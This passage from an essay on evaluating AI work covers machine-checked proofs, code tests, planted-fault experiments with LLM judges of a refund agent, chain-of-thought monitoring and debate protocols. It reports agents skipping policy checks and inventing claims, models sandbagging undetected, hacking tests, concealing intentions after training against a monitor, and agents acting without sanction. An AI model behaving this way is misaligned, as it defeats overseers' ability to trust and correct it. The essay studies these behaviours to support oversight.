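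She does have to read the formal statement carefully. The checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, but someone still has to confirm that it matches what the mathematicians meant. Small slips can change the problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may become a different one that is easier to prove. An author may also assume conditions that no object satisfies, which makes the theorem true but means it doesn't apply to anything.

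The volume of proofs has made this work urgent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced a large collection of results from an internal model, along with Lean versions of proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results and found that 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

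When a result has no complete certificate, mathematicians must still judge the argument by reading it, and they have little of the record of the model's work. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. When a certificate exists, the missing record doesn't make the proof less sound, but it does make it harder to learn how the model found the proof.

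AI can now also translate ordinary proofs into formal ones, an ability that Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes as changing mathematics. This should let proof checkers verify many more arguments, but an AI may then write both the proof and the formal statement that the judge relies on. The judge is safer if a person settles the formal statement before the AI starts work, because the AI then can't choose a version that suits its proof.

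Littlewood and Strigini described the equivalent problem for software in 1993. A proof about a program applies to formal descriptions of the program and its surroundings, and either description may be wrong. Someone could prove that a clinic's booking system never gives two patients the same appointment, and the proof would still hold even if patients with complex needs got no appointments.

Mathematicians also want conceptual understanding, which no checker tests. In a declaration published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026).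 In the past, someone who solved a famous problem usually had to find a new idea first, and colleagues then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce verdicts of true or false ever faster, the conditions in which such ideas develop may disappear.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has always changed. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively in the same way.

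The dispute is about what mathematics is for, and both sides can agree on what a certificate establishes. A checked proof of the right statement is enough to know that the statement is true, but it is only a beginning if people are to understand why. OpenAI came close to saying this in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, which described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

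### Code that passes its tests

Like proof checkers, software tests run automatically and give the same result regardless of what the author says, but they cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Maintainers, the people who look after a shared code base, also want more from a change than correct behaviour, because they will have to read it and build on it for years.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared automated tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. When METR's staff read the code, they found that none of it was ready to merge. Even working solutions lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards in other ways.

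For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR later asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they also turn down good human work. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would. Newer models would probably have more of their changes accepted, but the test results alone couldn't show this.

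Maintainers can turn some of what they want into results that a program checks. They can reject code that lacks documentation, or measure how much of the code their tests run. Each new check certifies a little more, but it also gives the AI another target. A model can satisfy a rule about documentation by writing comments that help nobody. For now, a maintainer reads the code to judge whether a stranger will understand it in two years.

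### Right answers from nonsensical steps

When mathematics is marked only by the final answer, an answer can be correct even if the reasoning behind it makes no sense. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found this in pilot experiments for *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their work on debates about code and logic. They asked judges to vote only on the final answer, and models kept reaching correct answers by illogical steps.

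One explanation was that the models had memorised the answers. To test this, Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems that had appeared only in the previous few months. The models, most obviously the Qwen models, still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. Elasky and colleagues concluded that this kind of mathematics was a poor setting for debate, because an opponent can expose a bad step without showing that the answer is wrong. They now favour grading with a rubric whose items are separate claims that a judge can check.

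A correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues examined solutions to school mathematics problems whose final answers were correct. With the best earlier method, 14.0% of these solutions contained a reasoning mistake. Their own methods, which also used feedback on the reasoning steps, reduced the share to 3.4%. OpenAI warned in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that rewarding only the final result may reward an unaligned process.

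How much bad reasoning matters depends on what the judge wants to certify. If she needs one number and can check it, bad reasoning does no harm. The rule of three also still applies, so 3,000 correct answers on independently chosen problems limit the failure rate on problems of the same kind to about 1 in 1,000, whatever reasoning the model wrote. But she can't use the written solution to teach a student, or assume that the method will work on a different kind of problem. For that she needs to know why the answers were right, and the written steps may have had little to do with it.

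### Research with a score and research without one

Some tasks in AI safety research have measurable results, while for others the only early evidence is someone's opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and had a measure for each one. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

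A measure of this kind lets a judge compare methods without hearing anyone's case for them. It certifies only an improvement on that measure in the models tested. The score would also improve if a method taught a model to hide its deception from the test, so the judge has to rule that out by other means. Results on small models also don't show what the method would do to a much larger one.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models choose which research to do by asking them to pick the better proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. If the pairs count as independent trials, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way, so the model may have done barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near 50%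 and one below it.

The labels in *TASTE* are judgments, because nobody had carried out both proposals in each pair and compared the results. Doing so could take months per pair, and a proposal that fails with one team might have succeeded with another. In practice, a laboratory funds one proposal and never sees the result of the other. Whoever chooses has to rely on reasons, including those in the proposals, which their authors wrote to win.

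What a judge can establish from results thus varies widely with the task:

| Task | What the result certifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factoring a number | This answer is correct | Whether the next answer will be |
| Routine work with an accurate automatic check | A failure rate below about 3/n on similar cases | Rarer failures, unfamiliar cases and silent faults |
| Driving in a given city | Rates of common crashes there, after many miles on public roads | The rate of deaths, until the distance is very large; other conditions, such as snow |
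| Control of an aircraft or reactor | Modest reliability | The very high reliability that the task requires |
| A machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true, given its axioms | Whether it says what people meant, and whether anyone understands the proof |
| Code that passes its tests | Correct behaviour on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether maintainers can live with the code |
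| Mathematics marked by the final answer | The answer, and a success rate on similar problems | Whether the reasoning is sound or would carry over to other problems |
| Research with a measurable score | An improvement on that measure in the models tested | Effects that nobody measured, and other models |
| Choosing between research proposals | Almost nothing before someone does the research | Which proposal is better |
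| Designing a store for nuclear waste | Almost nothing before the decision | Whether the store will hold |

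## Faults that leave the result unchanged

A judge can't tell from correct refunds alone which ones the agent paid without the eligibility check, however many she examines and however capable she is. Suppose two pharmacists each give a patient the right box of penicillin. One checked the patient's allergies first. The other didn't, but that patient happened to have none. An inspector who sees only the two boxes has no basis for treating the pharmacists differently, whatever her training.

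If a faulty run and a clean run look the same to the judge, she is equally likely to flag either one as faulty. More skill or better instructions would change that probability, but it would still be the same for both runs. To tell them apart, she has to see something more, such as the pharmacy's computer log.

The argument covers a single pair of runs and applies less well to habits. The careless pharmacist will eventually serve someone who is allergic to penicillin, and that result will be very different. A judge can therefore discover some bad habits from results alone, if her trials include the cases in which those habits do harm and she can tolerate the harm.

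### Comparing each faulty run with its clean original

*Recall* is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. It is a poor measure of whether the judge can detect faults, because a judge that flags every run has perfect recall. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi therefore plants faults in copies of clean runs and compares the verdicts on the copies with those on the originals. *Paired discrimination*, which Ghafouri used to score the judges of clinical agents, is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals. One of Mohammadi's judges, a small model, flagged 397 of 400 runs, with a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of −0.01.

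The runs come from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and its reply may assert only what it has observed. Nothing forces the agent to comply. The payment tool, like a real one, will issue a refund even if nobody has checked that the order is eligible.

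A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Another program then altered one step in a copy of a clean run and replayed it, so that every response still came from the simulated desk. It did this 50 times for each of six types of fault, for a total of 400 runs. Mohammadi gave them to two judges, both built on Qwen2.5 14B, a model small enough to run on a workstation. One judge saw only the request and the agent's final reply, while the other saw every step and was told to check each against the procedure.

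| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall (paired discrimination) | Step-checking judge: recall (paired discrimination) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up the order again and never reads the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Pays a refund without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
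| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The reply-only judge flagged three-quarters of the unauthorised refunds, but it flagged their clean originals just as often. It tended to flag replies that announced a refund. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, and none of 50 in which the agent rightly passed on an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order. Some faults can occur only where a refund is due, so recall on them was high. When Mohammadi reran this judge in October on a newer version of the software that runs the model, its recall on the first four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

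A judge who checked the payments instead of the replies would do somewhat better. In 75 of the 200 faulty runs with an unchanged reply, the agent had refunded the full price when it should have deducted a restocking fee, and the payment would show this. In the other 125, the customer got the right refund or referral, so checking the payment would not reveal the fault.

### What the record recovers

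The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, without hearing arguments for or against any run. An evaluator who worries about being persuaded can therefore refuse the agent's memo, keep its log and still find much of what the result doesn't show. She may not need a model to read the log. Mohammadi also wrote a program that applies eight fixed rules to it. The program caught every fault of four types, missed every fault of the other two and raised no false alarms.

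However, strict rules can be brittle. A ninth rule, which required the steps to follow the script's exact order, caught all the repeated order lookups that the first eight had missed. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed those eight rules, most of them because the agent had handed a case to a person more than once.

A judge that has the record may still not compare it with the reply. The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 offered the same apology voucher. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although the log showed no subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found each correct and approved the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 cases, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

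The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw. Mohammadi tested these differences separately in the October rerun, after publishing predictions. A judge that saw only the reply but was told to check every step still scored about zero on the faults that left the reply unchanged. One that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply scored 0.69. It caught every unchecked or wrong refund, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. The judge needed the record to catch these faults, and the instruction to use it accounted for the rest of the improvement.

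### How much a flag is worth

Three-quarters of the runs in this test were faulty. In ordinary use faults are rarer, and false alarms then matter much more. Suppose 5% of runs are faulty. Over all six types, the reply-only judge had a recall of 0.613, and it flagged 33% of clean runs. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that fall on faulty runs, would be

(0.05 × 0.613) / (0.05 × 0.613 + 0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 0.09.

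In 1,000 runs, it would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty runs and 314 of the 950 clean ones. Someone who investigated the flagged runs would check about eleven for each real fault they found, and would still miss 19 faults. Picking runs at random would find one fault in every twenty runs.

The step-checking judge would have perfect precision at the rates Mohammadi observed. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which would lower its precision to 0.55.

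These numbers come from two small models and one simulated desk, and the faults were planted, whereas real agents fail differently. When Mohammadi let the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, the rules found 13 faulty runs. In all 13 the agent had stopped too early, which changes the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of them, along with 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the passed ones. With so few faulty runs, neither judge was clearly better. The reply-only judge's zero on the planted faults would hold for any model, because the replies were identical. How well a judge detects faults from the record depends on the model and on which faults the agent tends to commit.

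### Silent faults in ordinary work

Evidence from other tasks suggests that agents often reach the right result in the wrong way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs on τ-bench, a test where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. GPT-5 read each full transcript alongside the company's policy and looked for forbidden actions, false statements about policy or data, claims of actions the agent hadn't taken, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Depending on the model and the task, 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one such violation.

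On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without violations, the ranking reversed, with Kimi at 27% and Mistral at 16%.

People then read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as tainted and confirmed about 94% of them. The flags were therefore mostly right, but this check did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. The totals also count a small misstatement of policy the same as a forbidden refund. Many of the faults were false statements to customers, which a judge would see in the conversation but not in the database.

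*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 programming runs that had passed their tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent repeated failed attempts, undid its own progress, skipped checks or worked in a confused order. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The paper scored each run by comparing it with a map of the routes that other successful runs had taken on the same task.

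If a judge wants one working patch, a clumsy search only wastes time. But the same habit is alarming if she plans to run the agent on a live database, where it can't undo a failed attempt. An unusual but sound route may also get a lower score.

### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

The log in Mohammadi's experiment included a scripted line of thought for each step, so the experiment can't separate the value of an agent's reasoning from the value of its actions. Ghafouri separated them and found no overall benefit from the reasoning, but the errors in those runs were planted, so the agents had never decided to commit them. When a model decides to cut a corner, its chain of thought may contain the decision.

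Korbak and colleagues argue that because training mostly rewards the final answer, the chain of thought may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a test of this on models given misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer didn't mention it. The answer almost never acknowledged an influence that the reasoning left out. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it, so even a judge who read both would have missed the cause.

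A *monitor* is an automated judge that reads an agent's work and flags suspicious behaviour. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that monitors that read an agent's chain of thought can far outperform monitors that read its actions and outputs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study and OpenAI's later *Monitoring Monitorability*, and concludes that access to the chain of thought often improves monitoring substantially.

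Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this gain *uplift* and want developers to publish it for every new model. A fall in uplift may mean that the chain of thought has become less informative or that monitors have become better at reading actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but their tests differ too much for anyone to rank the companies.

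The chain of thought has recently become less informative in at least one leading model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored chains on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares monitors that read only the chain, only the actions, or both, finds that Astra's chain reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mainly because Astra writes shorter chains, some of them nearly empty. On most tasks the gap largely closes when the chains are equally long. It remains on two tasks, where Astra's chain tends to give a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

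Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but only part of the improvement was encouraging. On some tasks, Astra was more open about what had influenced its answers. On a sabotage test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to do so. The monitor that read both the chain of thought and the actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

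Whether a model's actions or its chain of thought matters more depends on the misbehaviour. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, where the model must act to cause harm, monitors that saw its actions caught far more than monitors that saw only its chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that saw both missed almost nothing. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought made the chain less revealing, but its actions still appeared in the log.

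*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to see in actions. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or pretended not to. When OpenAI instructed both models to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A general monitor that OpenAI uses in production read the full record, including the chain, and flagged almost none of the sandbagging. A specialised monitor that read only the chain caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging, even when Sol was instructed to avoid detection, but less than 11% of Astra's under the same instructions. As with Mohammadi's judges, a monitor that had the evidence could still miss the fault if it hadn't been instructed what to look for.

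The chain of thought remains informative when a task is too hard to do without one. OpenAI gave the models secret mathematics problems that required long reasoning, to solve alongside ordinary programming work, and the monitor that read everything always noticed. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Sol solves half of the competition problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

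Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. They also point to a more ordinary weakness, that a monitor may not be in use when it is needed. After OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned action against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

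### Training can make the reasoning less informative

Davies and Bearman warn, citing Baker and colleagues among others, that penalising a model when a monitor finds bad intentions in its chain of thought gives the model an incentive to hide the intentions and keep the behaviour. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and a developer who looks only at the number of alarms will think the training worked.

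Anwar and colleagues produced this effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it to pass visible tests on programming tasks without being flagged by a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify *hacks*, programs that passed the visible tests without solving the task. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other programs, so a flag was no longer evidence of hacking.

Ordinary training for efficiency can also remove information from a model's reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, its chains of thought became somewhat less complete and readable, even though the training did not penalise their content.

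Their remedy rewards a chain for being informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain z with output o is

r = (1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log of the average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all the chains zₖ],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the output and |o| is the output's length. If the same output would have been equally likely after any of the chains, the reward is zero, because reading this particular chain tells a judge nothing about what the model did. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback on how to fool one. A further constraint limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given chain, which makes it costly to develop a private code.

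After this training, the monitor flagged 37.4% of the hacks and 3.9% of the other programs. Without the constraint, it flagged 54.5% of the hacks but also 20.1% of the other programs. The difference between the two rates is about 34 percentage points in both cases, but the constrained version is much more useful when hacks are rare. If 5% of programs were hacks, about a third of the monitor's flags would be correct with the constraint, compared with an eighth without it. When training only rewarded longer chains, the monitor caught just 3.9% of hacks, even though the chains had nearly the same average length.

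The improvement can occur because a model starts to reveal a strategy it still uses, or because it switches to a different strategy and gives reasoning that matches. Either change helps a judge, but the monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the remaining hacks.

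## What an argument tells a judge that the result does not

A judge with the whole record can still miss the line that matters, as OpenAI's general monitor missed sandbagging. The clinic's manager has several thousand lines of log and perhaps an afternoon to read them. Someone who already knew what was wrong could tell her in a sentence, and she could check it herself.

That sentence might give her a *certificate*, meaning something she can check quickly that settles a question. Suppose an opposing AI names a patient with a spinal condition who asked for a long appointment in March, couldn't upload the letters and still has no date. She can confirm with one phone call that the new rule has turned somebody away. But to show that the rule has turned nobody away, the agent would have to take her through every request for a long appointment.

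The opposing AI might instead give the manager a line number in the log, where the agent's own trial run shows long appointments falling almost to zero. This is a *pointer*, because the manager already had the evidence and only needed to know where to look. An outcome-only judge can't use a pointer into the log.

A judge can also learn from an argument about a harm she wasn't measuring. Suppose a manager judges a booking system by its average wait, which leaves out anyone who never got an appointment. Her figures are accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal the omission. Once someone points it out, she can change her measure to count those people too.

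The agent can defend itself in the same ways. If the long appointments had moved to a partner clinic, it could list the new bookings for her to confirm. Whoever is speaking, she relies on a phone call, a log entry or a count. If a lead is false, she loses the time it takes to check.

### One proof or two opponents

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, describes precisely how much a limited judge gains from listening. Suppose an AI wants to convince her that 8,051 is not prime. On her own, she could try dividing it by each prime in turn until she reached the twenty-third, 83, which divides it evenly. If the AI gives her the factors 83 and 97, she can check the claim with one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly as the numbers get larger.

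Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They ask which questions q the judge can settle with different kinds of help.

| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class of problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | H(q) is true | P | Is 83 × 97 equal to 8,051? |
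| One written proof, x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP | Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90? |
| A claim x and an opponent's reply y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P | Does White have a move after which every reply by Black allows checkmate? |
| Two opponents taking many turns | The same pattern, with more turns | PSPACE | Exactly how many primes are there below a given 100-digit number? |

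PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class in the table contains the one before it. Nobody has yet proved that NP is larger than P, though most researchers believe it is.

In the last example, the judge can't check a total that an AI simply announces, because counting that many numbers is impossible. An opponent helps the judge catch a false total, as a smaller case shows. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. The judge asks her to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half in turn. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.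 A 100-digit range would take about 330 rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

A judge can also decide any problem in PSPACE with a single untrusted prover if she asks it well-chosen random questions. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, as evidence of how much interaction can help. The guarantee depends on her controlling the questions, so she loses it if she only listens to whatever the prover volunteers.

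Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The analogy assumes that the judge, H, never gets tired, applies its test without error, can't be charmed and can settle the last small question for itself. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make their best move. A count of primes divides neatly into two smaller counts, but a dispute about whether a booking rule is fair may not, and a dishonest debater may construct an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

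Even a certificate can be too long for the judge to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which one side provides the certificate and the two sides then debate whether it would pass the check, so the judge doesn't have to run the whole check herself.

### Whether a score is good

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a company selling an AI model for a million dollars. The model is right 80% of the time on test data. The buyer can confirm that figure, but she can't tell from it whether to buy the model. The data may be so noisy that no model could do better, or a much simpler model might reach 95%.

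Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turn this into a mathematical question. Let L(h) be the error rate of the model on offer and L* the lowest error rate that any model of its type could achieve. The buyer wants to know whether

L(h) ≤ L* + ε,

where ε is the shortfall she will tolerate. She can estimate L(h) from a random sample, and the size of the sample doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. If she already knows that some model of this type is almost perfect, L* is close to zero and the test result is enough. Otherwise L* is hard to estimate, because it depends on models that she has never seen.

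The seller can help by giving her what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss. Suppose the clinic wants a rule that predicts a missed appointment for every patient who lives beyond a certain distance. The seller's rule is wrong for 12% of patients. To show that no other distance would do much better, the seller points out that 10% of patients live within 5 kilometres and miss their appointments, while another 10% live more than 8 kilometres away and attend. A cut-off of 5 kilometres or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a shorter one is wrong about everyone in the second, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 10%. The clinic can check the two percentages on a modest random sample without trying any other rule.

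For rules that combine d such cut-offs, learning a good rule takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but checking one with the seller's help takes only about √d. With 10,000 cut-offs, the buyer would need about a hundredth of the data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The buyer chooses a small limit on the probability that a bad rule gets past her, and that limit holds even if the seller is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. In this first result, a "good" rule was one with an error rate at most about twice the best possible. Shafer reports later work that removes this factor of two, but also a proof that the buyer always needs at least roughly √d examples. For some types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking takes nearly as much data as learning.

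A complete record of the training would not replace the certificate. Even if the seller proved cryptographically that it ran every step as promised, the model might be poor because the data were skewed or the training got stuck.

Another of their protocols is for a buyer who needs answers that only the seller can look up. The buyer mixes in questions whose answers she already knows, and the seller can't tell which they are. The clinic's manager could similarly ask the agent for several weeks' totals, including one week she had counted herself.

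### Why free information shouldn't hurt

For an ideal judge, hearing more can't do harm. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever she wants, exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. Hearing nothing is equivalent to hearing pure noise, so any source is at least as good as silence. The reason is that she can always ignore what she hears and act as she would have done anyway. If u is the value of an action a, and s is what she hears, then

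E[maxₐ E(u(a) | s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)].

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a new booking rule is harmful. Approving a sound rule is worth 10, approving a harmful one is worth −20, and rejecting either is worth 0. On her own, she approves the rule, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Now she consults a critic who objects to 80% of harmful rules and 20% of sound ones. If she rejects the rule whenever the critic objects, her expected value rises to 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4.

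Blackwell's result assumes that using the information takes no time or money and that the problem stays fixed. But reading a long memo takes time, and some messages change what the judge wants, like the advertisement that turned a woman into a paperclip enthusiast. Even when both assumptions hold, arguments can do harm if the judge reasons badly. Suppose that only 5% of rules are harmful. An objection from the same critic raises the chance of harm to 17%, so the manager should still approve the rule. But she may confuse the critic's 80% success rate with an 80% chance of harm, and reject it. Her expected value is then 7.4 with the critic, down from 8.5 without it, even though everything she heard was accurate.

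The judge can also be wrong about how a critic or agent chose its arguments. In the 30% case, a critic rewarded for winning would object to every rule. If she knows this, she ignores its objections and still gets 1. If she believes it objects mainly to harmful rules, she rejects every rule and gets 0. The agent's memo could mislead her in the same way if she took its true statements for a fair sample of the facts.

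### Advisers who know what the judge will see

In Blackwell's setting, the source behaves the same whether or not anyone listens, but an adviser who cares about the verdict may behave differently when someone is listening. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) analyses experts who want their employer to think they are capable, and finds that the employer can do better by not watching what they do.

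His numerical example can be restated as a medical case. Half of a hospital's patients have a certain disease, and half of its doctors are good, but no doctor knows which kind they are. A good doctor always recognises the disease when it is present, but when it is absent, their impression is no better than a coin toss. A bad doctor's impression is always a coin toss.

If the hospital learns only whether each diagnosis was right, doctors do best by following their impressions, and they are right five times in eight. Suppose it also sees which diagnosis each doctor gave. If doctors still followed their impressions, the hospital would put the chance that a doctor is good at two in three after a correct diagnosis of the disease, and at zero after a missed case. If the patient was healthy, it would put the chance at one in two whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. Diagnosing the disease would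 therefore sometimes make a doctor look better and never worse, so doctors would stop following their impressions. In the best outcome that remains, every doctor gives the same diagnosis whatever they see. They are right half the time, and the hospital learns nothing about who is good.

Seeing a diagnosis after the doctor has made it can only help the hospital. The harm comes from the doctor's knowing beforehand that the hospital will look, which encourages conformity. To benefit from not looking, the hospital must commit to this in advance and keep the commitment even when the information would be most useful. Seeing the consequences of a diagnosis discourages conformity, because the doctor fears failure. In Prat's model, an employer who observes results more reliably can also safely watch actions more often. Watching how an AI works may therefore be riskiest for tasks such as long-range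 research, where results arrive too late to correct a good impression.

Prat's employer chooses whether to see what, for an AI, would be part of the record, so his result is also a reason for caution when an insulated judge reads the whole log. Anwar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model against a monitor of its reasoning. After that training, the monitor's flags were no longer evidence of cheating.

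The warning doesn't always apply. Prat cites an earlier result by Bengt Holmström that more information never hurts an employer who can tie pay to whatever she observes, which Prat's employer can't do. A developer who sets an AI's reward by a fixed formula is closer to Holmström's case, and a judge who forms an overall impression of the AI is closer to Prat's.

Prat also mentions a study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues suggesting that pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Investors in American mutual funds typically choose by yearly returns, while those who run pension plans first hear fund managers explain their strategies. The finding fits the theory, but Lakonishok and colleagues proposed other explanations too, and the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

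### Choosing between experts

Sometimes the judge can't check an argument and has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, other experts' agreement with them, assessments of their expertise such as credentials, their interests, and their track records.

A novice can use an argument directly, by seeing that its premises are true and support the conclusion. This is hard when the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. If the clinic's agent claims that better-prepared visits make consultation times vary less and therefore shorten queues, the manager may have to take its word for it. The opponent's claim that long appointments have almost disappeared is *exoteric*, because the manager can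 check it by counting them.

A novice can also use an argument as indirect evidence of who knows more. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first is probably better informed, even if the novice can't assess any of the answers. But this evidence can mislead her, because, as Goldman accepts, quick, smooth replies may come from practice in debating. He calls the proper use of such evidence "a very delicate matter". The problem is worse with an AI whose training rewards winning, because that training may improve its debating without improving its knowledge. The novice can't easily avoid the problem by working out the answer herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes that approach as extremely unpromising, since experts have a large advantage from their training.

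Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they copy one another. Goldman shows that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

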